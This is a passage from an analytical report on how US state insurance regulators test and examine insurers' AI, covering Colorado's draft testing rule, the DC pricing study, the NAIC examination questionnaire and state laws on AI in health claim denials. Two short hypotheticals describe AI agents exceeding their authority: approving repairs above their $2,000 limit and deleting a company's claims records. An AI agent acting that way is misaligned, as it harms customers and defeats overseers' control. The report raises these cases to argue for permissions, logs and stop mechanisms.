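The coefficient stays exactly the same only if the group has no effect on the outcome or its share does not vary with the factor. Real data almost never satisfy either condition. The Academy made a similar objection, noting that a regression estimates its coefficients jointly, so adding a variable often changes the others. Logistic regression is more sensitive, because its coefficients can change even when the new variable is unrelated to the old ones. The draft sets no tolerance, so a change in the fourth decimal place would count. Read literally, the test would fail nearly every ECDIS variable at any insurer that reached this stage.

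Adding a tolerance would solve that. A harder problem is that the draft has insurers run the comparison on their own decisions and prices, whereas the car example used claims. The insurer that never records the group charges $660 in the city and $340 in the country. Two drivers in the same place pay the same price, so a regression of price on place gives a city surcharge of $320 whether or not it includes the group. The insurer therefore passes, although $120 of the surcharge comes from which group lives where.

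When a model's prices follow strictly from its inputs, the variable test can miss the proxy effect it is meant to find. In practice, coefficients will usually move a little, because human underwriters depart from the formula and a simple regression only approximates a complex model. But that movement would partly reflect how poorly the regression describes the insurer's method, which has nothing to do with race. A sounder test would use data on deaths instead of underwriting decisions. Life insurers often wait decades for that data, and a small company would have too few deaths for a reliable comparison, so the Division would probably need to pool data from many insurers.

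### Errors, small samples and controls

Wrong guesses about race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 75% of the applicants whom an insurer labels Black are in fact Black, and so are 10% of those it labels white. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets approved, then:

measured gap = true gap × (0.75 − 0.10)

A true gap of 7 points would show up as about 4.6 points, and the insurer would stop testing.

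The errors can also make the measured gap larger than the true one. BIFSG uses addresses, so it is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods. If those applicants are also wealthier and easier to approve, the people still labeled Black have lower approval rates than Black applicants as a whole. Milliman calls the method "fairly accurate, but certainly not perfect" and notes that names and addresses cannot reliably reveal some people's race even in theory. Neither the Colorado draft nor the District of Columbia's report gives an error rate for the people it classifies. Without one, nobody can tell whether a measured gap of 4.6 points is really 3 or 7. An insurer could estimate the error rate by asking a sample of customers for their race and comparing the answers with BIFSG's estimates.

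With hundreds of thousands of applications, a gap of half a point can be statistically significant, which is presumably why the draft adds a check on the size of the gap. But when an insurer has only a few hundred applications, even a serious gap may not be statistically significant. The Academy asked the Division to consider how smaller insurers, including fraternal ones, should test when they have too few applicants of each race.

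The draft partly deals with this by adding each year's applications to the earlier ones, so a small insurer's sample would grow. But old decisions would stay in the data. A company that replaced a discriminatory model in 2025 could keep failing the test because of its 2024 refusals. At a large insurer with a long clean record, a new model's bad results could go unnoticed for several years.

The choice of controls can also create a gap or hide one. The Academy questioned why the five controls left out health history. If one group's applicants are in worse health on average, a test without health history will show a gap that comes from ordinary medical underwriting. Some insurers would then have to run the variable test unnecessarily, which would make that test's flaws matter more.

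Controlling for policy type can hide a racial gap in prices. Suppose an insurer's software steers Black customers toward small policies that ask few health questions and cost more per $1,000. A regression that controls for policy type compares those customers with white customers who bought the same expensive product, so the difference disappears. The Academy wanted narrower categories than the draft's, because "permanent" insurance mixes products with different guarantees, underwriting and expected death rates. Narrow categories are better for judging whether a product's price is fair, but they reveal less about how people ended up with that product. Running the regression both with and without policy type would address both questions with little extra work.

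The draft gives no reason for setting the limits at five points and 5%, and the Academy offered no number of its own. The same five-point gap in approval rates can reflect very different gaps in refusal rates. If an insurer approves 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, Black applicants are twice as likely to be refused. If it approves 50% and 45%, they are 10% more likely to be refused. Under a limit on the ratio of refusal rates, the first case would count as much worse, which is probably how most people would see it.

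### Why Colorado still has no testing rule

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft testing regulation for life insurers on September 27, 2023, held a hearing on October 19 and took comments until October 26, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). Insurers were to file their first results on April 1, 2024, but the Division had not adopted a rule by then. The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade group, proposed its own version on June 17, 2024, and the Division discussed it with the council at a public meeting on September 3, according to Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues' *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

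Colorado's governance regulation already required life insurers to describe their tests in the annual reports due from December 2024. Companies asked how they could describe tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance had not yet specified, and in October 2024 the Division excused them from that part of the report. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the December 2025 reports and required the description after that, which suggests that the Division expected to have a rule by late 2026.

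On June 10, 2026, the Division reissued the bulletin without an end date and added car and health insurers, as ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports. For each type of insurance, the waiver now lasts until the Division adopts testing rules. The rest of the governance regulation still applies. But more than five years after the legislature passed the statute, no insurer has had to report a test result under the draft, and Colorado has no findings to publish.

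In its bulletins, the Division doesn't explain why it has not adopted a rule, but the record suggests some reasons. The method is in dispute. According to Milliman, several industry groups found the draft too prescriptive, and some commenters proposed other tests. The Academy suggested letting the commissioner approve changes as techniques for inferring race improved. The Division may also be short of specialists. Carlton Fields, a law firm, wrote after an early stakeholder meeting that the statute makes insurers police themselves because the Division lacks the resources or expertise to do it.

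Consumer groups wanted car insurers to follow the life insurance framework almost unchanged. Insurers replied that traffic violations and where a customer parks are ordinary rating factors in car insurance, though they might count as outside data in other types of insurance. They also warned that testing could slow the approval of new rates.

Disagreement over the method is probably the main cause. During the same three years, the Division finished its governance regulation, which did not require choosing a statistical test, and extended it to two more types of insurance. Choosing a test means deciding how large a racial gap the law allows, which the legislature left open when it wrote "reasonable correlation". An interim rule could have avoided that decision by requiring insurers to report their approval rates and prices by estimated race, without setting a threshold. The Division would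 then have had three years of data to help it choose one.

### What the District of Columbia found

In Washington, DC, the insurance department ran the test itself, as a market conduct examination. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) collected records of quotes, premiums and losses from 23 car insurers, covering January 2019 to December 2021. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm that had also helped Colorado carry out its statute.

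An earlier examination of particular insurers' pricing models concluded that they worked as intended and contained nothing that would directly introduce bias, but it could not show whether they had biased effects. The new study looked at what people paid instead of how the models worked.

The consultants analyzed only policies covering one driver and one car, which made up 64% of the city's car policies. They used BIFSG to assign each driver to the most likely racial category. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. On average, Black drivers paid $326, or 46%, more than white drivers.

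The department then asked how much of the gap "allowed factors" could explain. It allowed a factor if an ordinary person could understand why it affects the risk (such as driving record) or if nobody would expect it to correlate strongly with race (such as gender). Accounting for age, driving record, the car's age and one other factor reduced the gap to $295. Adding marital status, coverage limits, lapses in earlier insurance and a few more reduced it to $271, so the allowed factors explained about a sixth of the gap.

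The remaining $271 does not measure illegal discrimination. The department did not collect credit-based scores, homeownership discounts or the value of the car, all of which can change a premium. It suspects that credit scores and discounts explain part of the gap, but it has not decided whether they should justify it, since both are correlated with race. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) criticized the draft report for leaving out such socioeconomic factors. The department also lacked most data on past claims because it could not follow a driver from one insurer to another. It estimated that a claim adds only about $30 to the next premium, too little to explain much of the difference.

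The loss figures support the insurers' side. In a subset of 237,595 policies, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but insurers paid out 2.38 times as much on their claims.

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |

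A study found that Black drivers' premiums were $314 higher than white drivers', and their losses were $355 higher. If Colorado's "reasonable correlation" is read as a comparison of price gaps with cost gaps, this difference in premiums needs no correction. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the insurance industry quickly took the study as proof that car insurance prices are not unfairly discriminatory.

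A group can cost more on average while insurers still overcharge many of its members, because a factor that stands in for race raises the price for careful drivers too. The claims data are also biased. The department noted that wealthier drivers can pay for small losses themselves without filing a claim, and that they are more likely to have off-street parking and well-kept roads. Driving records, one of the allowed factors, may partly reflect where the police make stops. The study shows a large gap in prices and a larger one in losses, but it can't show how much of either comes from a proxy for race. Like the credit score comparison that consumer advocates used in Colorado, it lacks a model of claims that includes both race and the insurers' actual rating factors.

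The DC figures also show, with real prices, the weakness in Colorado's size check. The average premium for all these single-car policies was $884. Black drivers paid 17% more than that, well over Colorado's 5% limit. Hispanic drivers paid 20% more than white drivers but 4% less than the overall average, so a test built like Colorado's would have excluded them from further analysis.

The department set no limit on how large a gap is acceptable. It raised two possible rules for later: requiring action from any insurer whose gap is above the market's median, or setting a maximum gap that shrinks every year. Under the median rule, some insurers would always have to act, however small the gaps became, and if all of them had large gaps, half would not have to act. Setting a maximum avoids both problems, but someone has to justify the number.

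The department also proposed a balancing test that would weigh how well a factor predicts claims against how strongly it acts as a proxy for race. An insurance trade group had told Congress that it had studies linking credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. The department replied that it would accept hard braking itself as a factor, because its relevance is obvious, but that an insurer using a stand-in for it should have to pass the balancing test. Car sensors can now record braking directly, which weakens the case for using credit as a substitute.

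The study also provides some evidence about how much testing insurers do without a rule. When the department asked insurers about their practices, none mentioned doing anything to reduce possible bias in a rating factor before using it, or even checking whether the factor was correlated with race. The answers cover car insurers in one city up to 2021, before any state had issued the Model Bulletin, and some companies may have tested without saying so. Still, the answers cast doubt on the idea that encouragement alone will lead insurers to test.

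No company had to refund customers or change a price as a result of the report. The department recommended more research on why claims differ and a process for finding factors that correlate with race but have no sensible link to losses.

### New York's approach, and Connecticut's proposal

New York's 2024 circular letter expects insurers to look for disproportionate effects and less discriminatory alternatives, but it gives them more discretion than Colorado's draft does. When New York proposed the letter, InsuranceNewsNet's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* quoted an observer who was struck by its detailed testing obligations, including specific metrics, and thought it consistent with Colorado's approach. The letter and Colorado's draft differ in what an insurer does after finding a gap.

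| | Colorado's draft rule | DC study | New York's circular letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | Each life insurer that uses ECDIS | The regulator and its consultants | Each insurer that uses ECDIS or AI |
| What the test covers | Approvals and premiums | Mainly premiums, compared with losses | Underwriting and pricing |
| Gap that triggers action | 5 points, or 5% above the average premium | None set | No fixed number |
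| Next step | Find the ECDIS variable responsible and correct it | Further study | Explain the gap, then look for a less discriminatory method |
| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted | Finished in 2024 | In effect as guidance |

Insurer 2 in the first set of examples approved 90% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants. Under Colorado's draft, its testing would be finished for the year. In New York, it would have to decide whether the four-point gap is a disproportionate effect. If so, it would have to give a lawful reason and then check whether another model could serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

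New York asks the better question, because an insurer can answer it by building the alternative model and counting approvals, without depending on whether coefficients shift. But each insurer judges its own results, so two insurers with identical numbers could reach opposite conclusions and both have files that look complete. Colorado's fixed limits would at least make insurers' results comparable. A rule combining Colorado's trigger with New York's remedy would be stronger than either state's current approach.

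The ongoing testing that Rodriguez reported in Connecticut's December 2026 proposal would also cover claims, while neither Colorado's draft nor New York's letter has insurers test how they handle claims. Ongoing testing will reveal discrimination only if it includes results by group, since a claims model can stay accurate on average while underpaying one group of customers. Connecticut's 2024 bulletin already mentions bias testing, so the department has a basis for asking for those results.

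The proposal's requirement for a way to halt unauthorized AI actions addresses a different kind of failure. Suppose an AI agent authorized to approve car repairs of up to $2,000 starts approving larger ones, or closes claims it should have passed to a person. An annual regression might reveal this a year later, or never if the mistakes affected every group equally. A spending limit in the payment system would block the first oversized payment, and a switch that suspends the agent would keep it from closing more claims while staff reopened the ones it had closed.

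## How state regulators examine an insurer's AI

Insurers write their own AI controls and run their own tests for discrimination, and a state insurance department usually sees the results only if it examines the company. Departments have examined insurers for more than a century, but until 2026 examiners had no shared list of questions about AI. The NAIC spent much of that year piloting one with twelve states.

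### How an examination works

State statutes give regulators the power to examine insurers, and most follow the NAIC's Model Law on Examinations. An insurer must give examiners access to its books, records and computer files, and the commissioner can suspend the license of a company that refuses. The insurer normally pays for the examination. Financial examiners review companies based in their state at least every five years. Market conduct examiners mostly respond to signs of a problem, such as a rise in complaints, and often begin with a letter or a request for documents.

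In a claims examination, examiners typically get a list of every claim the company closed in a certain period, draw a random sample, and read those files. They check whether the company investigated properly, answered on time and paid what the policy promised. The NAIC's Market Regulation Handbook sets a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims. Above that rate, examiners presume the errors are a general business practice.

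This method works well for human mistakes, which tend to be scattered, but software repeats a mistake on every case of the same kind. Suppose a car insurer's software underpays every repair to an aluminum-bodied car, and those cars make up 2% of its claims. A random sample of 50 files has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. On average it includes one, which looks like an isolated mistake, and the error rate stays well below 7%. An examiner who knew that the developers had trained the software on few photographs of aluminum panels could pull 50 files on those cars and find the same error in all of them, so examiners have good reason to ask about the model before choosing files.

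At the end of an examination, the examiners write a report. Under the NAIC's model law, the company has up to 30 days to dispute it, and the commissioner then adopts the report, rejects it or holds a hearing. The final report usually becomes public, but the examiners' working papers stay confidential. The commissioner can order the company to stop a practice, correct it, repay customers or pay a fine, and in serious cases can suspend its license. Many cases end in a negotiated agreement.

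The fines are small for a large company. The NAIC's model Unfair Trade Practices Act caps them at $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $25,000 and $250,000 if the insurer knew or should have known it was breaking the law. States set their own amounts. An order to repay customers can cost far more. If software shortchanged 20,000 customers by $100 each, refunds would total $2 million.

An insurer's answers are not automatically confidential. The states that tried the NAIC's questions planned to rely on their examination powers to keep answers confidential, according to *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a client note from the law firm Foley & Lardner. The firm advised insurers to find out which law protects their answers, use any required forms, and mark every document before sending it. These steps matter most when a department sends questions outside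 a formal examination.

### One claims model, four exhibits

State examiners question insurers about AI using the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until mid-2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that the NAIC renamed it to reduce confusion about its purpose, because it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Examiners can add it to a market conduct or financial examination or send it by itself. They still follow the NAIC's existing handbooks when choosing companies.

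The NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0 at the end of August. It has four questionnaires, called exhibits. Regulators can choose which exhibits to use and can remove or add questions. To illustrate what examiners would learn from it, suppose a car insurer uses a vendor's model to estimate repair costs from customers' photographs. The model handles 20,000 claims a year, averaging $2,000 each, or $40 million in total. The insurer pays estimates under $3,000 automatically. For larger ones, a human adjuster sees the model's estimate and decides.

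In **Exhibit A**, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business and how many of them it introduced recently. It also counts the models in those systems by type (GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and everything else). It gives separate counts for models with a direct impact on consumers and models with a material financial impact. The car insurer would enter its photo system in the claims row and count the model as "other", with a direct impact on consumers, because its output can settle a claim.

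Examiners can also request a list of the company's models for the areas they care about. For each model, the insurer gives its name, its use, the wider process it belongs to, its effects on consumers and the company's finances, and the company's own risk rating. A company that already keeps an inventory can offer to submit it in place of the counts. If the AI is minor or unrelated to the subject of the examination, the examiners can stop there.

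**Exhibit B** covers the AIS Program. The department can use a narrative version, in which the insurer describes its program at length, or a checklist of questions. One checklist item has sixteen parts, and the insurer cites a document and page number for each. The topics include consumer complaints about AI, staff training, notice to customers, and oversight of vendors' models.

The narrative version gives examiners more information about the photo model. The insurer has to explain whether a human is involved, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If it laid off half its adjusters, the examiners would have reason to doubt that the rest have time to question the model's estimates. The insurer also describes how it tests vendors' models and whether the people who tested its own models were independent of the developers.

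**Exhibit C** is a form of fifteen fields for each high-risk model. The car insurer might fill in some of them like this.

| Field | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Developer | Outside vendor; the insurer cannot modify the model |
| Role | Automates estimates under $3,000; advises an adjuster on larger ones |
| Limitations | Few training photographs of aluminum-bodied cars |
| Testing | Compared estimates with repair shops' invoices before launch; checks accuracy every quarter |
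| Last test | Fourteen months ago |
| Regulatory action over the model | None |

Two of these answers contradict each other, because if a company checks accuracy every quarter, its last test should not be fourteen months old. Examiners can also use the limitation to decide which claim files to pull.

**Exhibit D** lists 24 kinds of data, including aerial images, criminal convictions, income, social media, voice analysis and "Age, Gender, Ethnicity/Race", and has a blank row for others. For each kind that went into the model, the insurer explains how the model uses it and whether it came from inside the company or from a vendor. The photo model would need entries for image analysis, vehicle data and past losses. If it adjusts for local labor rates, it would also need one for location. The location entry should prompt a follow-up, because using ZIP codes may lead to lower payments for the same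 repair in some neighborhoods.

The form would not show examiners whether an insurer's AI unfairly discriminates. In Exhibit C, the insurer describes its tests, including any for unfair discrimination, but does not have to submit results by race or neighborhood. The District of Columbia's insurance department got closer to an answer for car insurance prices by collecting policy records and measuring the gap itself. A department could do the same with claims under its ordinary examination powers, and the Supplement would help it decide which records to request.

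### Who decides which models are risky

Each company sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk and go into Exhibit C. If the car insurer rates its photo model "moderate", the examiners may never receive the form that discloses the problem with aluminum-bodied cars. The main safeguard is the list of models, which shows the rating beside a description of what the model does. A regulator who notices the low rating can still request the details.

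Those ratings depend on inherent risk, which Version 5.0 defines as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before any controls. Underpaying customers is not an economic loss to an insurer unless someone catches it, so a model that underpays thousands of people could have a low inherent risk. The definition comes from the handbook for financial examiners, and it suits their job of checking that the company can pay its claims. For market conduct, the rating should also count how many customers a mistake could affect and how much each would lose. Version 5.0 also deleted a definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers.

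Materiality has a similar flaw, because the draft doesn't specify which figure to compare with the threshold. The regulator can set a dollar threshold or let the company use its own, as long as the company explains it. If the car insurer's threshold is $10 million, the photo model is material when measured by the $40 million that passes through it each year, but not when measured by a 5% underpayment, worth $2 million a year. The model should still be counted among those with a direct impact on consumers, but the insurer is also supposed to consider materiality when it decides whether the model is high-risk.

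The draft separates systems that automate a decision, those that suggest an answer, and those that only "support" a person with information. Support systems are left out of the direct-impact count, though they can still affect customers. A program that summarizes claim files for adjusters could be labeled support, but if the summary omits a medical bill and the adjuster never sees it, the adjuster will not pay it. Imsirovic of AM Best listed claim summaries among the uses that need meaningful review by someone with enough information, time and authority to reject the result.

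He also told the commissioners that companies most often answer questions about governance by saying a human is in the loop. Most of those answers came in conversation, and he had not seen much written documentation. The Supplement improves on this by requiring insurers to name a document and a page.

Exhibit B is legally weak because, under its instructions, the questions are not meant to create new requirements. In most states, an insurer can therefore answer that it has no written AIS Program without breaking any rule. But in Colorado, which took part in the pilot, a life, car or health insurer that uses outside consumer data would probably be admitting a violation of the state's governance regulation if it gave that answer.

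The answers are also confidential, so customers, researchers and other insurers can't use them to compare companies. The NAIC could publish combined results from Exhibit A, as it already does for its surveys, and report, for example, how many of the examined insurers let software deny claims. The good reasons for protecting a company's fraud rules or its vendor's trade secrets don't apply to totals.

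### The pilot and version 5.0

The pilot officially began in March 2026, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The twelve states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Florida took part although neither has issued the Model Bulletin. Some states used the questions in an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The states' regulators met almost weekly to compare notes.

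In December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said that ten insurers would take part in the pilot (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The NAIC's August 2026 updates gave the number of states but not of companies. If the final number was near ten, the pilot was large enough to reveal confusing questions but too small to show much about how insurers in general control their AI. Regulators also chose the companies rather than sampling them at random.

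The NAIC surveyed the participating companies about the experience, and it used the early responses and the states' comments to write version 5.0. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, gives the main ones:

- Regulators now explicitly request an inventory of models, which earlier drafts only implied.
- The materiality and inherent risk definitions follow the financial examiners' handbook.
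- Insurers count GLMs separately from other models, so a regulator can see whether a company's AI is mostly standard pricing statistics.
- Generative and agentic models have their own columns, and the draft defines agentic AI for the first time.

Counting generalized linear models (GLMs) separately is a sensible answer to the long-running dispute over whether they are AI. Companies no longer have to argue that a GLM isn't AI to avoid looking like heavy AI users, and regulators can still ask about GLMs. The draft notes that GLMs can also cause unfair discrimination and need the same attention to data, validation and monitoring.

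The exhibits cover AI agents in less detail. Imsirovic said the evidence of control over an agent should be concrete: tested permissions, a log that lets the company reconstruct what happened, a way to stop the system and return it to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it. Exhibit C has a general field for guardrails but no field for any of these. In Exhibit B, insurers explain how they assess a system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed, which gives examiners a chance to ask further questions.

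Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that misinforms a customer with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. An employee can correct the chatbot's mistake, but the company might never recover from the deletion. An examiner would want to know what each system has permission to do, which the model's name and version number would not reveal.

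Even an unchanged model can become more capable. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better at simulated cyberattacks, without any retraining, when given ten times the computing budget. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. If an insurer filled in Exhibit C honestly in March and gave the same model new tools in April, the form would still look accurate.

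Under the proposal that Rodriguez reported, Connecticut may soon require companies to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, instead of only asking whether they have one.

The NAIC planned to release version 5.0 for 30 days of comment in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider a final text at its fall meeting. That meeting was scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas, according to the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026). It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted the Supplement there, as no report of a vote had appeared by early December. The working group is also losing its chair, Wisconsin commissioner Nathan Houdek, who stepped down as commissioner on December 4, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026).

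Adoption would make the Supplement a standard option for examiners, but each department would still choose whether to use it. The NAIC's updates through August described meetings, surveys and drafts but did not mention any problem that examiners had found by using the questions, so they do not show whether the Supplement works. A better test would be to examine the same companies with both the Supplement and an ordinary review of claim files, then compare how many errors each found.

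### Industry objections and the regulators' replies

Before the pilot began, trade groups for life, health, property and mutual insurers and for reinsurers objected to its design in a joint letter. Their main complaint, Hilton reported, was that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. They also objected that it had no set length, that regulators might start it before they had finished the questionnaire, and that a company could be punished for what it disclosed. They wanted participation to be voluntary for companies and regulators to use the answers only to improve the questionnaire.

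The most serious objection is about punishment. A company that searches hard for flaws in its models has more to disclose than one that never looks, so penalties during a trial would reward companies for not looking. But a regulator who learns during a trial that software is underpaying customers can't reasonably ignore it. A fair compromise would be to waive fines for problems that a company reports itself but still require it to repay customers.

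The regulators did not promise that. Foley & Lardner noted that some were assuring participants they would not use the pilot to check compliance, but that each state could make participation mandatory. The firm told clients to treat a request as the early stage of an examination, since the answers could affect how risky a regulator considers the company. Ommen replied that the pilot would be instructive and that regulators would consider refinements afterward.

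Life insurers sent more detailed requests in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter from their trade group, ACLI. Comparing the letter with version 5.0 of the tool shows which requests were met.

| Life insurers' request, December 2025 | Version 5.0, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Focus on direct effects on consumers | Partly adopted; insurers also count models with a material financial impact |
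| Define "AI system" and "AI model" clearly | Adopted |
| Let an existing inventory replace Exhibit A | A company may suggest it |
| Accept answers given to another state in the past 12 months | Regulators may accept them if they are still current |
| Leave out algorithms that make no autonomous decisions | Rejected; GLMs and models that advise a human count |
| Write a separate tool for financial examinations | Rejected |
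| Drop Exhibit D | Rejected |
| Name the model laws that protect the answers | Rejected; each state cites its own law |

ACLI argued that market conduct and financial examinations have different purposes, procedures and legal powers, so one questionnaire would serve both badly. According to NAIC minutes (2026), one regulator replied that AI belongs in the scope of all oversight, and another that financial risk cannot be separated from potential harm to consumers. The drafting group had considered splitting the questionnaire later, but kept a single version for now because regulators lacked resources.

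ACLI wanted the financial questions removed because the draft seemed better suited to consumer harm. The mismatch is real, but in version 5.0 it could hurt consumers, because the financial examiners' definitions of risk and materiality apply to everything. Including two sets of definitions in one questionnaire would solve this without doubling the paperwork.

ACLI's objection to Exhibit D is weaker. Regulators can't look for proxy discrimination without knowing what data a model uses, and a company that follows the Model Bulletin should already have most of that information in its files. Still, filling in the table by hand for every model would be tedious, and the term "personal financial information" is vague.

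### How much public enforcement there is

State insurance departments have taken very little public enforcement action over insurers' AI. Mondaq had found no sign of such enforcement in spring 2025, and the District of Columbia's pricing study led to no refunds. There is no well-known case of a department fining an insurer or ordering refunds specifically because of an AI system.

The better-known public actions are of other kinds. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth after researchers reported that an algorithm sold by its Optum business underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The letter told the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that it was not discriminatory, but imposed no penalty. In January 2025, the Texas attorney general, rather than the state's insurance commissioner, sued Allstate and its subsidiary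 Arity, accusing them of secretly collecting drivers' location data through phone apps and using it to justify higher premiums. That case mainly concerns how the companies got the data.

The record may be this short for innocent reasons. Most states' bulletins are recent, and examinations take time. Departments settle many problems informally, and some problems never become public because the company fixes its model when examiners start asking about it. A commissioner who fines a company for underpaying claims may also have no reason to mention that software calculated the payments.

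But the record would be the same if examiners had not looked closely, and so far more evidence supports that explanation. Regulators had no common questions about AI until the pilot, and they say they lack resources. Exhibit C has a field for past actions over a model, including fines, refunds and informal agreements. The answers could eventually show which explanation is right, but they are confidential, so outsiders would learn this only if the NAIC published the totals.

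### Compared with the EU's self-assessment

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require developers to check life and health insurance pricing systems before anyone uses them. US state insurance departments normally examine a system after it has started making decisions, and only at companies they pick. If a life insurer's underwriting model wrongly refused people with well-controlled diabetes, the EU check could catch the error before anyone was refused, while a state examiner might find it only after hundreds of people had gone without coverage.

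Prevention under the AI Act depends on the company's own check, so a developer that never thought to look at the results for diabetics can declare in good faith that its system complies. A state examiner comes from outside the company and can legally demand the test results, read the refusals and interview the underwriters. European supervisors will also be able to inspect systems once the Act's duties apply.

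The EU has a better way of deciding which models are risky. Its law makes the life underwriting model high-risk regardless of the insurer's own rating, while an American insurer could rate the same model "moderate" and leave it out of Exhibit C. The NAIC could do the same without a new statute by listing uses that always belong in Exhibit C, such as refusing an applicant, setting an individual's price or denying a claim.

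The Supplement covers more of an insurer's business than the EU's high-risk list does. The car insurer's photo model, with $40 million in annual claims, is not on the EU's list, but an examiner in any of the twelve pilot states could ask when it was last tested.

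## Human review when software helps deny health claims

State examiners ask insurers whether a human is involved when an AI system makes a decision. Thirteen states have passed laws that limit how health insurers use software to refuse treatment, and many of these laws require a clinician to make the decision. Patients have also sued two of the largest insurers, UnitedHealth and Cigna, alleging that the companies used software to make decisions they had promised to leave to medical staff.

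### Where software enters utilization review

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether a treatment is medically necessary for a particular patient. It can happen before the treatment (prior authorization), during it, or afterward. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), insurers have long used decision trees to approve requests automatically. For example, if the form for a knee scan shows six weeks of physical therapy, the request might be approved without anyone reading it. Newer systems learn from the insurer's past decisions to predict how it would decide a new request, so they can repeat its past mistakes.

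The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 71% of companies selling individual major medical policies in the NAIC's health survey were using or exploring AI for utilization management. Few said they used it to deny requests. But software that approves the easy requests also determines which ones a reviewer sees, and it may attach a recommendation to deny them.

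### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 1120 was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to support the review, but they must periodically assess the tool and revise it to keep it accurate.

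Before SB 1120, California's Health and Safety Code already let only a licensed physician or a competent health professional refuse a request as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. SB 1120 mainly added requirements for the software itself.

RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts thirteen states with such laws. Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed California in 2025, and Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws in 2026. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start on January 1, 2027, and the one in Illinois starts a year later.

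Indiana would bring the count to fourteen under a broader definition. Its 2026 law covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. An insurer cannot leave downcoding to AI unless a person has first reviewed the medical record, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* (2026).

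The wording differs from state to state, and each version leaves insurers some room.

| Rule | Examples | What an insurer might still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot be the only basis for a refusal | Nebraska, Alabama | Have a clinician confirm the software's recommendation without reading the file |
| Only a licensed clinician may refuse | California, Washington | Give each clinician hundreds of refusals a day to sign |
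| The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Utah | Set targets that leave a minute for each judgment |
| The tool must consider the patient's own clinical history | Alabama, Maryland | Use a model that learned from other patients, as long as it also takes in this patient's record |

States use audits, reports and disclosures to check compliance. The Texas insurance commissioner can audit an automated review system at any time. Maryland insurers must report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the Insurance Department and on their websites. In Washington, a notice refusing prior authorization must give the credentials and specialty of the clinician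 who oversaw the decision, under the Washington State Legislature's *E2SSB 5395*.

A regulator can learn from a report or a notice that a qualified person was in charge, but needs an audit to find out how closely that person looked at the claims.

### Connecticut's rules for state employees

In early 2025, state senator Saud Anwar, a lung specialist, proposed banning AI from Connecticut insurers' decisions about patient care. The state's insurers replied that such decisions remained in the "domain of humans" (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025, *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*). Connecticut passed a law that year that limits insurers' use of AI but does not ban it.

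On September 16, 2026, Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced separate rules on AI in two public plans, the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal workers. Together the plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

The comptroller's office runs these plans and hires Anthem to process their claims. In February it announced, in *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (2026), that Anthem would also resume utilization management. The state can therefore set terms as Anthem's customer, without relying on its powers as an insurance regulator. A large private employer could write similar terms into its own contract. Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for every state-regulated health plan (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for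 state employee health plans*, 2026).

### The Cigna lawsuits

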